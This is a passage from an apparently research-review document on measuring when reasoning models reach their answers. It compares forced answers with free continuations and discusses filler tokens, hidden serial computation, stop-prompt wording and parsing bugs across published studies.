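| 2% | 90.1% | 32.4% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 88.2% | 91.2% |

Two percent of a trace is about 60 tokens, barely enough to restate the problem. The 90.1% probably reflects the model's ability to solve these problems from almost any starting point, though Wang and Zhu interpret it as a sign that the model commits to its answer even earlier than their main experiment could detect. In contrast to the free continuations, the forced answers improve as the written work accumulates, as one would expect if they depend on that work.

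The length of the continuations supports the same conclusion. From the 10% cut on MATH-500, continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, while the original trace had 2,163 left. The model wrote about as much as it would have anyway, rather than skipping to an answer it already had.

The baseline is easy to misread, however, because the average success rate of continuations can stay level even when prefixes matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed way of continuing, the probability of eventually answering correctly is not expected to rise or fall as the trace grows. Suppose a model solves a question in 80% of fresh attempts. After 500 tokens, half of its traces may have reached a state from which 95% of continuations succeed, and the other half a state from which 65% do. The average is still 80%, even though the prefix affects the chance of success.

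So, over a random sample of traces, an average of 89% after a prefix and 88% without one would not establish either that the model had the answer or that the prefix was useless. Researchers would have to compare different prefixes for the same question and see whether the continuations tend to reach different answers. Restricting the sample to successful traces also changes the average, because a trace that ended correctly is more likely to have had a good prefix. This selection alone can produce a modest advantage that grows as the cut moves later.

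Wang and Zhu reply that their baseline is consistent with early commitment. They think the model strongly tends towards the right answer from the start, and the prefix lets it reach that answer sooner and with less computation. That would still make their stopping system useful, but their results would no longer be evidence that reasoning in the prefix had produced the answer. A tendency to solve a problem when given 2,000 more tokens is also much weaker than already having an answer.

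They argue further that the prefix becomes essential on harder questions, and cite GPQA-Diamond. The direct comparison there gives only modest support:

| Model and benchmark | No prefix, majority vote | From 10% of the trace | From 50% of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B thinking, MATH-500 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-32B thinking, GPQA | 71.5% | 73.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, GPQA | 64.2% | 64.4% | 68.9% |
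| Qwen3-8B non-thinking, GPQA | 59.2% | 59.8% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.3% | 81.7% | 87.1% |

Fresh attempts do worse on GPQA than on MATH-500, so the model's ability to solve the question from scratch explains less of its success on GPQA. But the first 10% of the trace adds only 0.2 to 3.4 points, much as it does in maths. The first half adds 4.7 to 8.8 points, which may reflect real progress, selection of successful traces or both. The columns also measure slightly different things, since a majority vote usually scores higher than the average single attempt.

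Wang and Zhu's stronger claim depends on another comparison, in which eight fresh attempts scored 14 to 20 points below their stopping system on GPQA. Their appendix gives the difference as 20 to 37 points. This baseline may be too low. The majority vote of eight fresh attempts by Qwen3-32B was right on 71.8% of all MATH-500 problems, while a single full trace from the same model scored 82.0%. A vote among eight equivalent traces should not normally score ten points below one of them. The fresh attempts may have run under a tighter token limit or lost answers in parsing.

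The 87.6% in the table appears to be this 71.8% recalculated over the 82% of problems that the model solved. If so, a sounder baseline would be higher, and even less could be attributed to the early prefix.

### Damaging the prefix

Wang and Zhu also tried to find out whether the prefix mattered by damaging it. They took 50 problems on which the continuations of Qwen3-32B already agreed strongly and altered the end of the prefix before sampling again:

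| Change to the prefix | Correct from 10% of the trace | Correct from 50% of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Last 20% removed | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Last 30% shuffled | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 94.8% | 88.5% |

They conclude that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but a model that solved the problem again would show the same resilience, because the question remained intact. Damage mattered least in the early prefix, where there was also the least work to lose.

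The larger drop at the halfway point suggests that the model was using the later text, but it could also mean that a long stretch of random tokens interferes with a new attempt. Replacing the prefix with an equally long passage from an unrelated problem would help separate these possibilities, particularly if the researchers also forced an answer from each damaged prefix.

### How much room the model has to continue

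The result of a free continuation depends on how many tokens the model may use. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined apparent breakthroughs, points in a trace after which continuations suddenly begin to succeed. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, one small model seemed to have breakthroughs partway through its traces. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. The apparent breakthroughs had marked the points where the remaining work fit within the 1,024-token limit.

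Bulut therefore compared each prefix with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. If $\hat p(t;B)$ is the success rate after a prefix of $t$ tokens with $B$ more to spend, and $\hat R(t+B)$ is the success rate of fresh attempts with $t+B$ tokens, the advantage of the prefix is

$$\text{adv}(t) = \hat p(t;B) - \hat R(t+B)$$

The study tested two small models on 89 maths problems, giving 178 problem-model pairs. Bulut counted a prefix as indispensable if at least three-quarters of the continuations from it succeeded, its advantage was at least 0.5, and a fresh start with 4,096 tokens did not solve the problem. Only one pair had such a prefix, although in 84 others the model never solved the problem.

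Prefixes were still useful. Of the 13 pairs in which success came late in the trace, nine allowed an exact comparison, and the prefix beat the fresh start in all nine, typically by 31 points. With a larger limit of 8,192 tokens, fresh attempts reached the three-quarters mark in 11 of the 13 pairs. At least for these small models, the written reasoning mostly saved computation that the model could have repeated.

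A token limit may also explain why the success rate of Qwen3-32B's continuations on MATH-500 fell from 81.0% at the halfway point of the trace to 67.5% at the 90% point in Wang and Zhu's results. They suggest that later tokens disturb an answer the model had already reached. But they also capped each continuation at twice the length of the remaining trace. Near the end this cap is small, and a model that rechecks its work could run out of tokens before answering.

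The same issue affects a different use of free continuation. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) split traces at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", continued once from the end of every segment and took the most frequent answer. Across seven open models and two years of AIME problems, this answer was more accurate than the original trace's answer by up to 13 percentage points on one year's problems and 10 on the other's. Each year has 30 problems, so the largest gains were four problems in one year and three in the other.

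Hammoud and colleagues also found that the answers were more consistent on problems the model solved correctly. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) builds on a similar pattern. After a cut, a correct answer is more likely than a wrong one to reappear in a new continuation, so the paper treats reappearance as a sign of reliability. Neither finding requires the answer to be present at the cut, because a model will keep arriving at the same answer to an easy problem from many starting points.

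The accuracy gains also don't show that the partial traces contained better answers than the complete one. Hammoud and colleagues compared the vote with one original trace, not with the same number of fresh attempts. They also allowed 8,192 new tokens in every call, so continuing from late in a trace could make its total length well over the original's limit.

In one condition, they generated the original trace by always taking the most likely token, and in some runs they continued it the same way. Those continuations should have reproduced the rest of the original word for word, but the answers often varied. The formatting around the prefix, the fresh token allowance or small numerical differences must have changed the result.

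### Which quantity each method estimates

Forced answering yields $F_k(s)$, which often fell short of the eventual answer in Wang and Zhu's experiments. The cases with intermediate values suggest that unfinished work accounts for much of the difference. A wrong forced answer is therefore no reason to think the model will end up wrong.

Free continuations estimate $p_k(a)$. Wang and Zhu report only the probability of the correct answer, $p_k(a^*)$, so their "recoverable" problems are the ones the model is likely to get right in the end. Continuations can also agree on a wrong answer. In a small test with Qwen3-8B on GPQA, for four of the ten questions the model got wrong, at least six of eight continuations from the 10% prefix gave the same answer.

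Both measurements are scored against the ground-truth answer $a^*$, but neither estimates it directly, and neither estimates $R_k$, the answer that the text supports for a reader. In the counting example, $p_k(18)$ is 0.875 at the cut. A model that reaches 18 in seven of eight fresh attempts would have started with the same probability, so its chance of ending at 18 would not have changed, even though the text had gone from supporting no answer to supporting 12.

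## Does a forced answer report a state or start new computation?

According to the **readout hypothesis**, the model already has the forced answer when the researcher cuts the trace, and the stop prompt only gets the model to write it down. According to the **new-computation hypothesis**, the model works out the answer after the cut from the question, the trace and the stop prompt. The gap that Wang and Zhu measured between forced answers and free continuations is compatible with both hypotheses.

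In the counting example, the trace ended with "That makes 12," so a forced answer of 12 required little more than copying. If the researcher had cut the trace one sentence earlier, the text would say that the zero has two possible places and that the remaining digits can fill the other two places in six ways, but it would not contain the number 12. If the model still answered 12, it might have multiplied two by six while processing those words, or only after receiving the stop prompt.

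The hypotheses predict different results when a researcher changes the conditions:

| Change | If the model already has the answer | If the model works it out after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more tokens before the answer | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy rises on questions that take several steps |
| Remove the trace | The answer disappears, if the trace produced it | The answer survives if the question is easy enough |
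| Overwrite the answer in the model's internal state at the cut | The forced answer changes to match | There is no stored answer to overwrite |

A model could also be partway there, with the two and the six ready at the cut and only the multiplication left to do.

### Inside a one-token answer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the numbers computed for earlier tokens. Software keeps those earlier results in memory, in the KV cache.

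*Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives a short proof that text added after a prefix cannot change the stored results for the prefix, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The results at the first layer depend only on each token and its position, and those at every higher layer depend only on the layer below, at the same or earlier positions. So a stop prompt cannot overwrite an answer that the model has already stored, and any new computation must happen at the positions of the stop prompt and the answer.

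The model can do a good deal of computation while processing "Therefore, the final answer is", because each token passes through every layer and can pick up information from the question and the trace at each one. In the shortened counting trace, the lower layers could find the two and the six, and the higher layers could multiply them. Even copying a 12 already in the text takes some computation, because the network has to find the right number and carry it forward. The two hypotheses therefore differ in how much computation happens after the cut.

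There is a limit on how long a chain of dependent steps can be. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of basic operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, they calculate an upper bound that depends on the number of tokens $T$ in the sequence:

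$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

These operations are as small as one addition or multiplication, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can take thousands of reasoning steps. The bound depends only weakly on $T$. Adding a ten-token stop prompt to a sequence of 5,000 tokens raises it by about 0.06. The extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but hardly lengthen the chain of sequential operations. The researcher chooses these tokens in advance, so the model cannot use them to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

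The limit applies separately to each token the model writes itself. Each new token goes back in at the bottom layer, where it can carry a result from the previous pass. A multi-token answer therefore allows a longer calculation than a single-token answer, and an answer of unlimited length allows ordinary written reasoning.

### Reasoning that resumes after the cut

Koh and colleagues used the early-exit systems DEER and Dynasor-CoT to choose a stopping point, inserted the end-of-thinking token there and let the model write its answer. Some models carried on reasoning and later generated a second end-of-thinking token, whereas a model that treats the inserted token as the end of its reasoning should go on to a short solution.

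The researchers tested four reasoning models on five benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500, problems from the AMC and AIME mathematics competitions, and GPQA-Diamond. The share of answers that contained a second end-of-thinking token, averaged over the benchmarks, varied greatly between models:

| Model | With DEER | With Dynasor-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
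| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Model size alone does not explain the differences, since two of the models have 14 billion parameters. A second token never appeared when the model ended its reasoning by itself. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on MATH-500, the rate was low when the early exit removed less than a fifth of the trace, and about 40% when it removed more than nine-tenths.

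The text before the second token looks like the missing reasoning. It often contains "Wait", which almost never appears after that token. In 168 affected answers from R1-Distill-14B, the length of this text correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens the early exit had saved. Hard problems could increase both, so the correlation does not prove that the model resumed the same line of thought. But models also resumed reasoning more often when their trial answer at the stopping point was wrong. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B resumed in 76.6% of such cases.

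Counting second end-of-thinking tokens misses some of the resumed reasoning. With DEER, 513 of QwQ-32B's 2,087 answers contained "Wait", but only 387 of those had the second token. Models also sometimes reason when a prompt tells them not to. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), they may answer directly, reason and then produce another end-of-thinking token, or reason without producing one. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) uses this behavior to train a model to answer easy questions directly and return to reasoning on hard ones.

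To find out why the inserted token fails to end the reasoning, Koh and colleagues changed how much attention later tokens pay to it. At each layer, the network gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The researchers added a constant $\alpha$ to the score of the inserted token, at position $I$, for every later position $i$:

$$\tilde{s}_{i,I} = s_{i,I} + \alpha$$

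This multiplies the token's weight relative to every other token by $e^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 4$, the value they used for R1-Distill-14B, a token's share of the attention would rise from 1% to about 36%.

On MATH-500, this model had resumed its reasoning on 99 problems. With the added attention, it did so on only 19% of them, and its average answer length fell from 1,678 tokens to 777. Accuracy on these problems fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, a loss of 12 correct answers. Accuracy on the other 401 problems rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, so the intervention did not simply damage the model. The most likely explanation is that the extra text had been producing some of the correct answers. Accuracy also fell on GSM8K, from 84.1% to 68.2% on the 44 problems where the model had resumed its reasoning. On the remaining three benchmarks, there were only 35 such problems in total, and the model lost one correct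 answer.

But most answers did not need the extra text. In another experiment, the researchers placed an empty answer box directly after the inserted token. The model then wrote only 136 tokens on average, yet its accuracy across the five benchmarks was 74.2%, compared with 73.3% without the box. DEER stops a trace only when the model is confident in a trial answer, so at these points the model could usually give its answer at once. If traces were cut without regard to confidence, more answers would probably depend on further reasoning.

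### What a model can work out in a few tokens

Most forced-answer experiments use a stop prompt and a token limit to prevent long continuations, but the model may still work out an answer in the few tokens it has left. The easiest way to measure how much it can work out in those tokens is to force an answer without any reasoning trace.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three models without a reasoning phase on up to 800 questions from each of several benchmarks. The models either had to answer directly within 32 tokens (64 for the MATH competition problems) or could reason in up to 2,048 tokens. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a method closer to forced answering. It switched off the thinking mode of three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and either let each model respond freely or started its response with `The answer is \boxed{`.

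| Models and questions | Immediate answer | Free to reason in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MATH | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, GSM8K | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Average of four models, open-ended maths | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| Average of four models, multiple choice | 59.9% | 77.7% |
| Average of four models, yes or no | 74.7% | 83.9% |

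The last three rows come from Lei and colleagues. With almost no room to write, the four models in that study answered about a third of the open-ended maths problems correctly on average. Qwen-2.5-32B scored similarly, but Kurtulush's two smaller models solved only 5% to 23% of the problems in MATH and GSM8K. Scores were much higher on multiple-choice questions, where a model can recognise or guess the right option. A correct forced answer to a multiple-choice question is therefore weak evidence that the trace had already produced that answer.

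Kurtulush also found that direct answers became less accurate as problems required more dependent steps, while answers with written reasoning did not. The near-equal MMLU scores are harder to interpret because the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

Forcing an answer can itself lower a model's accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, the four models in Lei and colleagues' study averaged 83.9% when instructed to answer without reasoning. The prefilled answer box reduced this to 74.7%. The instructed responses already contained almost no written reasoning, so the 9-point drop must come from how the researchers obtained the answer. Some models still reasoned by writing their working inside the box. The researchers scored the answer in the first box even if the model corrected it later.

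School maths mixes several skills, so it does not show how many steps a model can take internally. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) isolates the number of steps with a path-finding task. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with several branches of equal length from a centre. It is also given the point at the end of one branch and must name the first point on that branch. Every branch looks the same near the centre, so the model has to trace the connections from the end towards the centre, and each additional link requires one more step.

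GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained only on whether their answers were right, learned to beat chance on problems with up to five steps. GPT-5.4, given a few examples and with its reasoning switched off, beat chance on problems with up to seven. The models were not necessarily reliable at those depths. Models trained instead to write out the steps solved problems with twenty, the most tested.

Five to seven steps are more than enough to multiply two by six. A stop prompt could therefore make the model do the last few steps of a calculation that was unfinished in the trace. The model would be much less likely to finish a long calculation this way. This fits Wang and Zhu's results, in which about a third of the failures were intermediate values.

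### Filler and repeated questions

The tokens of a stop prompt might help the model even if their meaning adds nothing. To test this, researchers insert filler, such as a row of dots or a list of numbers, between the question and the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots, but some later models do benefit.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve a chain of simple equations, such as "if $x = 51$ and $y = 2x - 21$, what is $3y - 79$?" The models had to answer immediately after the filler, and the filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. In a task that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose less, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2. Filler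 before the question did not help, presumably because the models had not yet seen the question.

A reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, also benefited. With an empty reasoning phase, its accuracy on the equations rose from 31% to 46%.

The researchers then looked for the intermediate results inside the network with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. For the equations, the value of $y$ was one of the two strongest numbers across the filler in 82% of the examples that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. In the task with two facts, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

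This forced answer combines stored material with new computation. The model had already retrieved the two facts when it reached the answer position, but it added them only then. The tokens of a reasoning trace could hold results in the same way, including ones that the text does not state.

Filler can improve accuracy even when the model can't use it to work on the problem. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. Filler improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect depended on the model, the task and the kind of filler. In one version of the multiplication task, the gain remained even when the researchers blocked the filler from attending to the question, so the model could not have used the filler positions to work on the problem.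 Some lists of words used as filler reduced another model's accuracy from about 91% to almost zero because it abandoned the short answer format.

Smaller models can also benefit. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, though models that were already good at the task gained less.

Repeating the question has a clearer rationale. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model processes the start of a question without access to the end. In a second copy, every token can draw on the whole question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) compared single and repeated prompts, without reasoning, in 70 combinations of model and test. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 combinations and never significantly worsened them. In one test,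 which asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with dots to the same length and found no improvement, even though the models they tested included DeepSeek V3. Brauer and colleagues saw a benefit, possibly because they used different tasks and showed the model five worked examples that contained filler.

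The advantage of repetition largely disappears when models can reason in writing. Leviathan and colleagues found five improvements, one loss and 22 ties in that setting. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B by 3.09 points when it had to answer directly, but by only 0.67 points under its default prompts. A reasoning trace often restates the question near its start, so a forced answer from an early prefix may be better than the no-trace baseline just because the prefix repeats the question.

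### Telling the two apart

**Token caps** are the simplest test. A researcher forces an answer from the same prefix several times, with limits of perhaps 1, 30 and 500 tokens. If the model gives the right answer only at 500, it needed to write more reasoning after the cut. If it gives the same answer at every limit, it needed no more written reasoning, but it could still have calculated the answer within its layers. Kurtulush notes that even a short cap of $m$ tokens allows $m$ passes through the network. The cap must also leave room for the answer. Koh and colleagues allowed 2 tokens for trial answers on GPQA, where the options are lettered, but 30 for the longer expressions in MATH-500.

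The no-trace baseline shows whether the trace made a difference, unless the model already answers correctly without it. The baseline needs the same stop prompt and length cap as the other forced answers, or it may measure a complete new attempt. When Koh and colleagues gave QwQ-32B an empty reasoning phase and no short length cap, it resumed reasoning in 60% of cases. Its answers averaged 4,794 tokens, about as long as its normal traces, and 79.7% were correct, compared with 83.1% after full reasoning.

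If the baseline fails and the forced answer succeeds, the trace contributed something, but perhaps only the information needed to compute the answer. In the shortened counting trace, the model might answer 24 without the trace and 12 with it, and still do the multiplication after the cut. A second baseline, with filler in place of the trace, would help to show whether the model benefited from the trace's content or only from its length. This baseline would need more than one kind of filler, because results vary so much between kinds.

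**Interventions on activations** can test whether the model uses something it stored before the cut. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of addition problems that differed in one fact, such as the age at which someone died. They copied the stored results at the filler positions from the first problem into the second and left everything else unchanged. The first problem's sum rose from 96th to 11th among the possible answers to the second, and the model gave that sum as its answer in 13% of cases. In the task with two facts, copying the 12 positions where the logit lens had found the relevant number produced 93% of the shift, while copying the other 41 did little.

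So the stored results affected the answer, but that does not mean the model had stored the answer itself, because changing a number also changes any sum later computed from it. Baherwani and colleagues add that activations from early layers may steer later computation without containing its result. The same caution applies to *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, in which Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso could often predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning, and reversed the answer in over half of cases by altering the activations.

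The most informative intervention for a forced answer would change a stored answer but not the information needed to compute it. In the shortened counting trace, the researcher would look for a representation of 12 before the cut and replace it with 15, while the text still gave two places and six ways. A forced answer of 15 would support the readout hypothesis. If the model still answered 12, it may have multiplied two by six after the cut, or the researcher may have missed another copy of the 12. The logit lens finds only results that correspond to words or numbers in the model's vocabulary, so failing to find a stored answer with it does not prove there is none.

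## How much does the result depend on the stop prompt and the protocol?

Researchers write the stop prompt and decide where to cut the trace, how many tokens the model may use and what counts as an answer. Each of these choices can change a forced answer even when the model, question and trace stay the same.

### Five wordings of the same request

Wang and Zhu tried five stop prompts on 100 MATH-500 problems, with each trace cut at 10% of its length. Three of the prompts open an answer box, as "Therefore, the final answer is `\boxed{`" does. The "direct" prompt is "Final answer:", and the "plain" prompt leads to a bare number with no box. The percentages are correct answers:

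| Stop prompt | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (box) | 41% | 28% | 23% |
| Original (box) | 35% | 27% | 26% |
| Soft (box) | 35% | 29% | 18% |
| Direct (no box) | 17% | 16% | 11% |
| Plain (no box) | 5% | 22% | 0% |
| None (free continuation) | 80% | 78% | 94% |

For Qwen3-32B, changing only the wording of the stop prompt changed accuracy by up to 36 points, nearly as much as the 39-point gap between the best prompt and free continuation. Wang and Zhu argue that the gap is independent of format, because it appeared with all five prompts. Their results support the existence of a gap, but its size varied with the prompt.

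They explain the differences by how far each prompt departs from the model's training text. A less familiar prompt should disturb the model more and widen the gap. They ranked the five prompts by expected disturbance, and the ranking exactly matched the order of the average gaps (a rank correlation of 1). A random ranking of five prompts would match exactly only once in 120 times, so luck is unlikely to explain the match if they fixed the ranking before seeing the results.

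But the ranking is their own qualitative judgement, and it matches perfectly only for the average over three models. The correlation calculated from their figures for each model is 0.97 for Qwen3-32B, 0.9 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B. The top three prompts also differ by only a few correct answers. The natural, original and soft prompts produced 92, 88 and 82 correct answers out of 300 attempts each. The direct and plain prompts produced 44 and 27, so the only clear division is between prompts with a box and prompts without one.

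That division has a simpler explanation. Models usually put the answer to a maths problem in a box, so a prompt without a box may produce more replies that are not answers or that the scoring software cannot read. Free continuations use no stop prompt, so their success rate is the same in all five comparisons, and any drop in forced accuracy, whatever the reason, widens the gap between the two. A score of 0 out of 100 for gpt-oss-120b looks more like a formatting failure than an effect on its reasoning. Wang and Zhu found no purely formatting errors among the 208 failures in their main experiment, but that experiment used the original prompt, not the plain one.

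### Choosing the wording

Boppana and colleagues kept the stop prompts that most often made the model answer immediately with one of the four option letters. This selects for compliance without testing fidelity, meaning whether the letter is the one the model favoured at that point. A prompt that made the model write "A" every time would get a perfect score. A prompt that sometimes drew the reply "I have not worked this out yet" would score lower, even if the reply was accurate.

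Choosing the stop prompt that gives the highest accuracy would create a different bias, because it would favour wording that helps the model finish the calculation. The purpose is to find out what answer the model had when its reasoning was cut off.

One partial check is to use the stop prompt on complete traces and compare the forced answer with the model's own final answer. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, found that the two agreed 98.3% to 100% of the time across their models and tests. They also wrote 96 artificial four-option questions in which the only clue to the right answer was a line in the trace that named a candidate. Forced answers were right 25% of the time when the cut came before this line, as expected from guessing, and 100% of the time when it came after.

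These checks show that the method can pick up an answer written in the trace, but they cannot show that the method is faithful before an answer appears there, because researchers have no independent record of the model's best answer at that point.

The same method may also work less well on some models. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, but a trained predictor did not show the same decline. The researchers suggest that the abrupt stop is unlike the model's normal writing, and that the model may then build a plausible answer from whatever it is working on.

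### Other choices in the protocol

Wang and Zhu's formula for a forced answer adds the stop prompt directly to the prefix, without an end-of-thinking token. As written, it leaves the model in its reasoning phase when the answer box opens. A box in that phase might hold a tentative result that the model would go on to check, whereas a box in the answering phase normally holds the final answer. Boppana et al. and Carlon et al. close the reasoning phase first, but a model may still continue reasoning after that.

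Comparisons also depend on whether a method allows "no answer yet". Forcing a choice among four options gives 25% accuracy by chance. If a reader model returns "N/A" and that counts as a miss, forced answering could score 25 percentage points higher on prefixes that contain no useful reasoning.

For questions with lettered options, Carlon and colleagues record the total probability of all the valid options as well as each option's share of that total. In the earlier example, option A's share was 0.5 but the total was only 0.04, so the model would have written something other than a valid option 96% of the time. Carlon and colleagues also add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same option, such as "A" with and without a space before it. They read the probabilities from the full vocabulary, whereas Boppana and colleagues recorded a letter's score only if the letter was among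 the 20 most likely next tokens.

Boppana and colleagues cap the forced answer at one token, while Wang and Zhu allow 64, which is enough for a short written calculation. The decoding method seems to matter less. All three studies take the most likely token when they force an answer, and Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference between this and random sampling, at least for one small model.

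Parsing errors can be mistaken for reasoning errors. Wang and Zhu found a bug in the software that cleaned up their forced answers. The software removed closing braces from the end of the text before it removed full stops, so it missed any brace followed by a full stop. It turned `12}.` into `12}`, which didn't match the correct answer, 12. Such a bug makes only the forced answers look worse, which widens the gap with free continuations.

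They corrected it before reporting their results and say the correction flipped 90 evaluations. The full number may be higher, because four of the five model configurations account for 56, and for the fifth, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, they extrapolate in the appendix from a pilot to about 170.

Even a small shift in where the trace is cut can affect the result. In the counting example, moving the cut back by one number removes the 12 from the prefix. A cut at 10% of the tokens can fall in the middle of a sentence or a number, while a cut at the end of a step is more likely to follow a finished result. Converting the stored tokens to text and back can also change the prefix, because the same text can sometimes be split into different tokens. Carlon and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by reusing the original tokens.

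If researchers instead cut at a fixed number of tokens, some traces will already have finished. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA-Diamond were still running. Scoring only the unfinished traces would measure performance on an unusual set of long traces, so Carlon and colleagues also count the natural answers of the finished ones.

Whether the trace has finished also matters. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Completed low- or medium-effort traces gave answers 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort traces cut at the same length. The gap was nearly the same (15.5 to 25.9 points) when the model wrote out its answer instead of the answer being read from its option scores. But when both traces were still unfinished at 512 tokens, the differences were small and mixed. Most of the advantage at that cut came from lower-effort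 traces that had already finished.

Accuracy at a cut is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy with no reasoning. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, Qwen3-14B was right 50.4% of the time with no reasoning and 60.0% with up to 512 tokens of it, a gain of 9.6 points. The content of the trace also mattered. Replacing it with an equally long trace from another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, averaged over several cuts. Shuffled or random tokens lowered accuracy less, so a trace from another question is not a neutral substitute for an empty one.

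### Is one step of reasoning enough?

The choice of stop prompt and protocol helps to explain two results that seem to contradict each other. Wang and Zhu found that when Qwen3-32B was forced to answer MATH-500 problems after 10% of its trace, only 34% of its answers were correct. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that in six of eight model-benchmark pairs, the first step was usually enough for a correct forced answer.

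Zhai and colleagues tested four models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces per problem. They kept the 1,880 traces that ended correctly, out of 2,520. For a trace of $N$ steps, they looked for the first step after which the forced answer was correct, $k^*$, and defined redundancy $\rho$ as the share of steps after it:

$$k^* = \min\{k \in \{1,\dots,N\} : \text{forced answer after step } k = a^*\}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

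Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%, and it was lower in every combination when an outside model supplied the answers. In one extreme case, a counting problem about seating people in a circle, the trace had 141 steps and $k^*$ was 1. The first step only set up the method, so the model must have worked out or recalled the rest when forced to answer.

The two protocols differ in several ways:

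| Choice | Zhai and colleagues | Wang and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-7B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-120b |
| Traces counted | Correct ones only | All |
| Cuts | Ends of steps, at most about 30 per trace | Every 10% of the tokens |
| Main result | First correct cut | Accuracy at each cut |
| End-of-thinking token | Inserted | Absent from the formula |
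| Stop prompt | "The final answer is" and a box | "Therefore, the final answer is" and a box |
| Answer | Most likely tokens, up to 64 | Most likely tokens, up to 64 |

**The difference in benchmarks** explains much of the conflict. Four of the six combinations in which one step was usually enough involve GSM8K, which Wang and Zhu did not use. On MATH-500, the median $k^*$ was 5 for R1-Distill-7B, 2 for DeepSeek-R1, and 1 only for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. For those last two models, the disagreement is larger than a median of 1 suggests, because their traces averaged 46 and 62 steps, so one step was only about 2% of the trace.

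The result also depends on problem difficulty within MATH-500. Qwen3-30B-Thinking needed an average of 1.0 steps at the easiest of the five levels and 30.5 at the hardest. Counting only correct traces shifts the sample towards easier problems.

Selecting correct traces explains part of the difference, but not all of it. Qwen3-32B's full traces were right on 82% of the problems. Even if all of its correct forced answers at 10% came from those problems, the forced answers would be right on only 34/82, or about 41%, of them. A median $k^*$ of 1 requires at least half to be right after the first step.

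Taking the first correct cut as decisive can inflate the average redundancy. If a forced answer had a 30% chance of being right at each of five cuts, independently, the chance that at least one was right would be $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Real answers at neighbouring cuts are not independent, so the effect would be smaller. It cannot explain the median of 1 either, because that median means at least half of the answers were right at the first cut.

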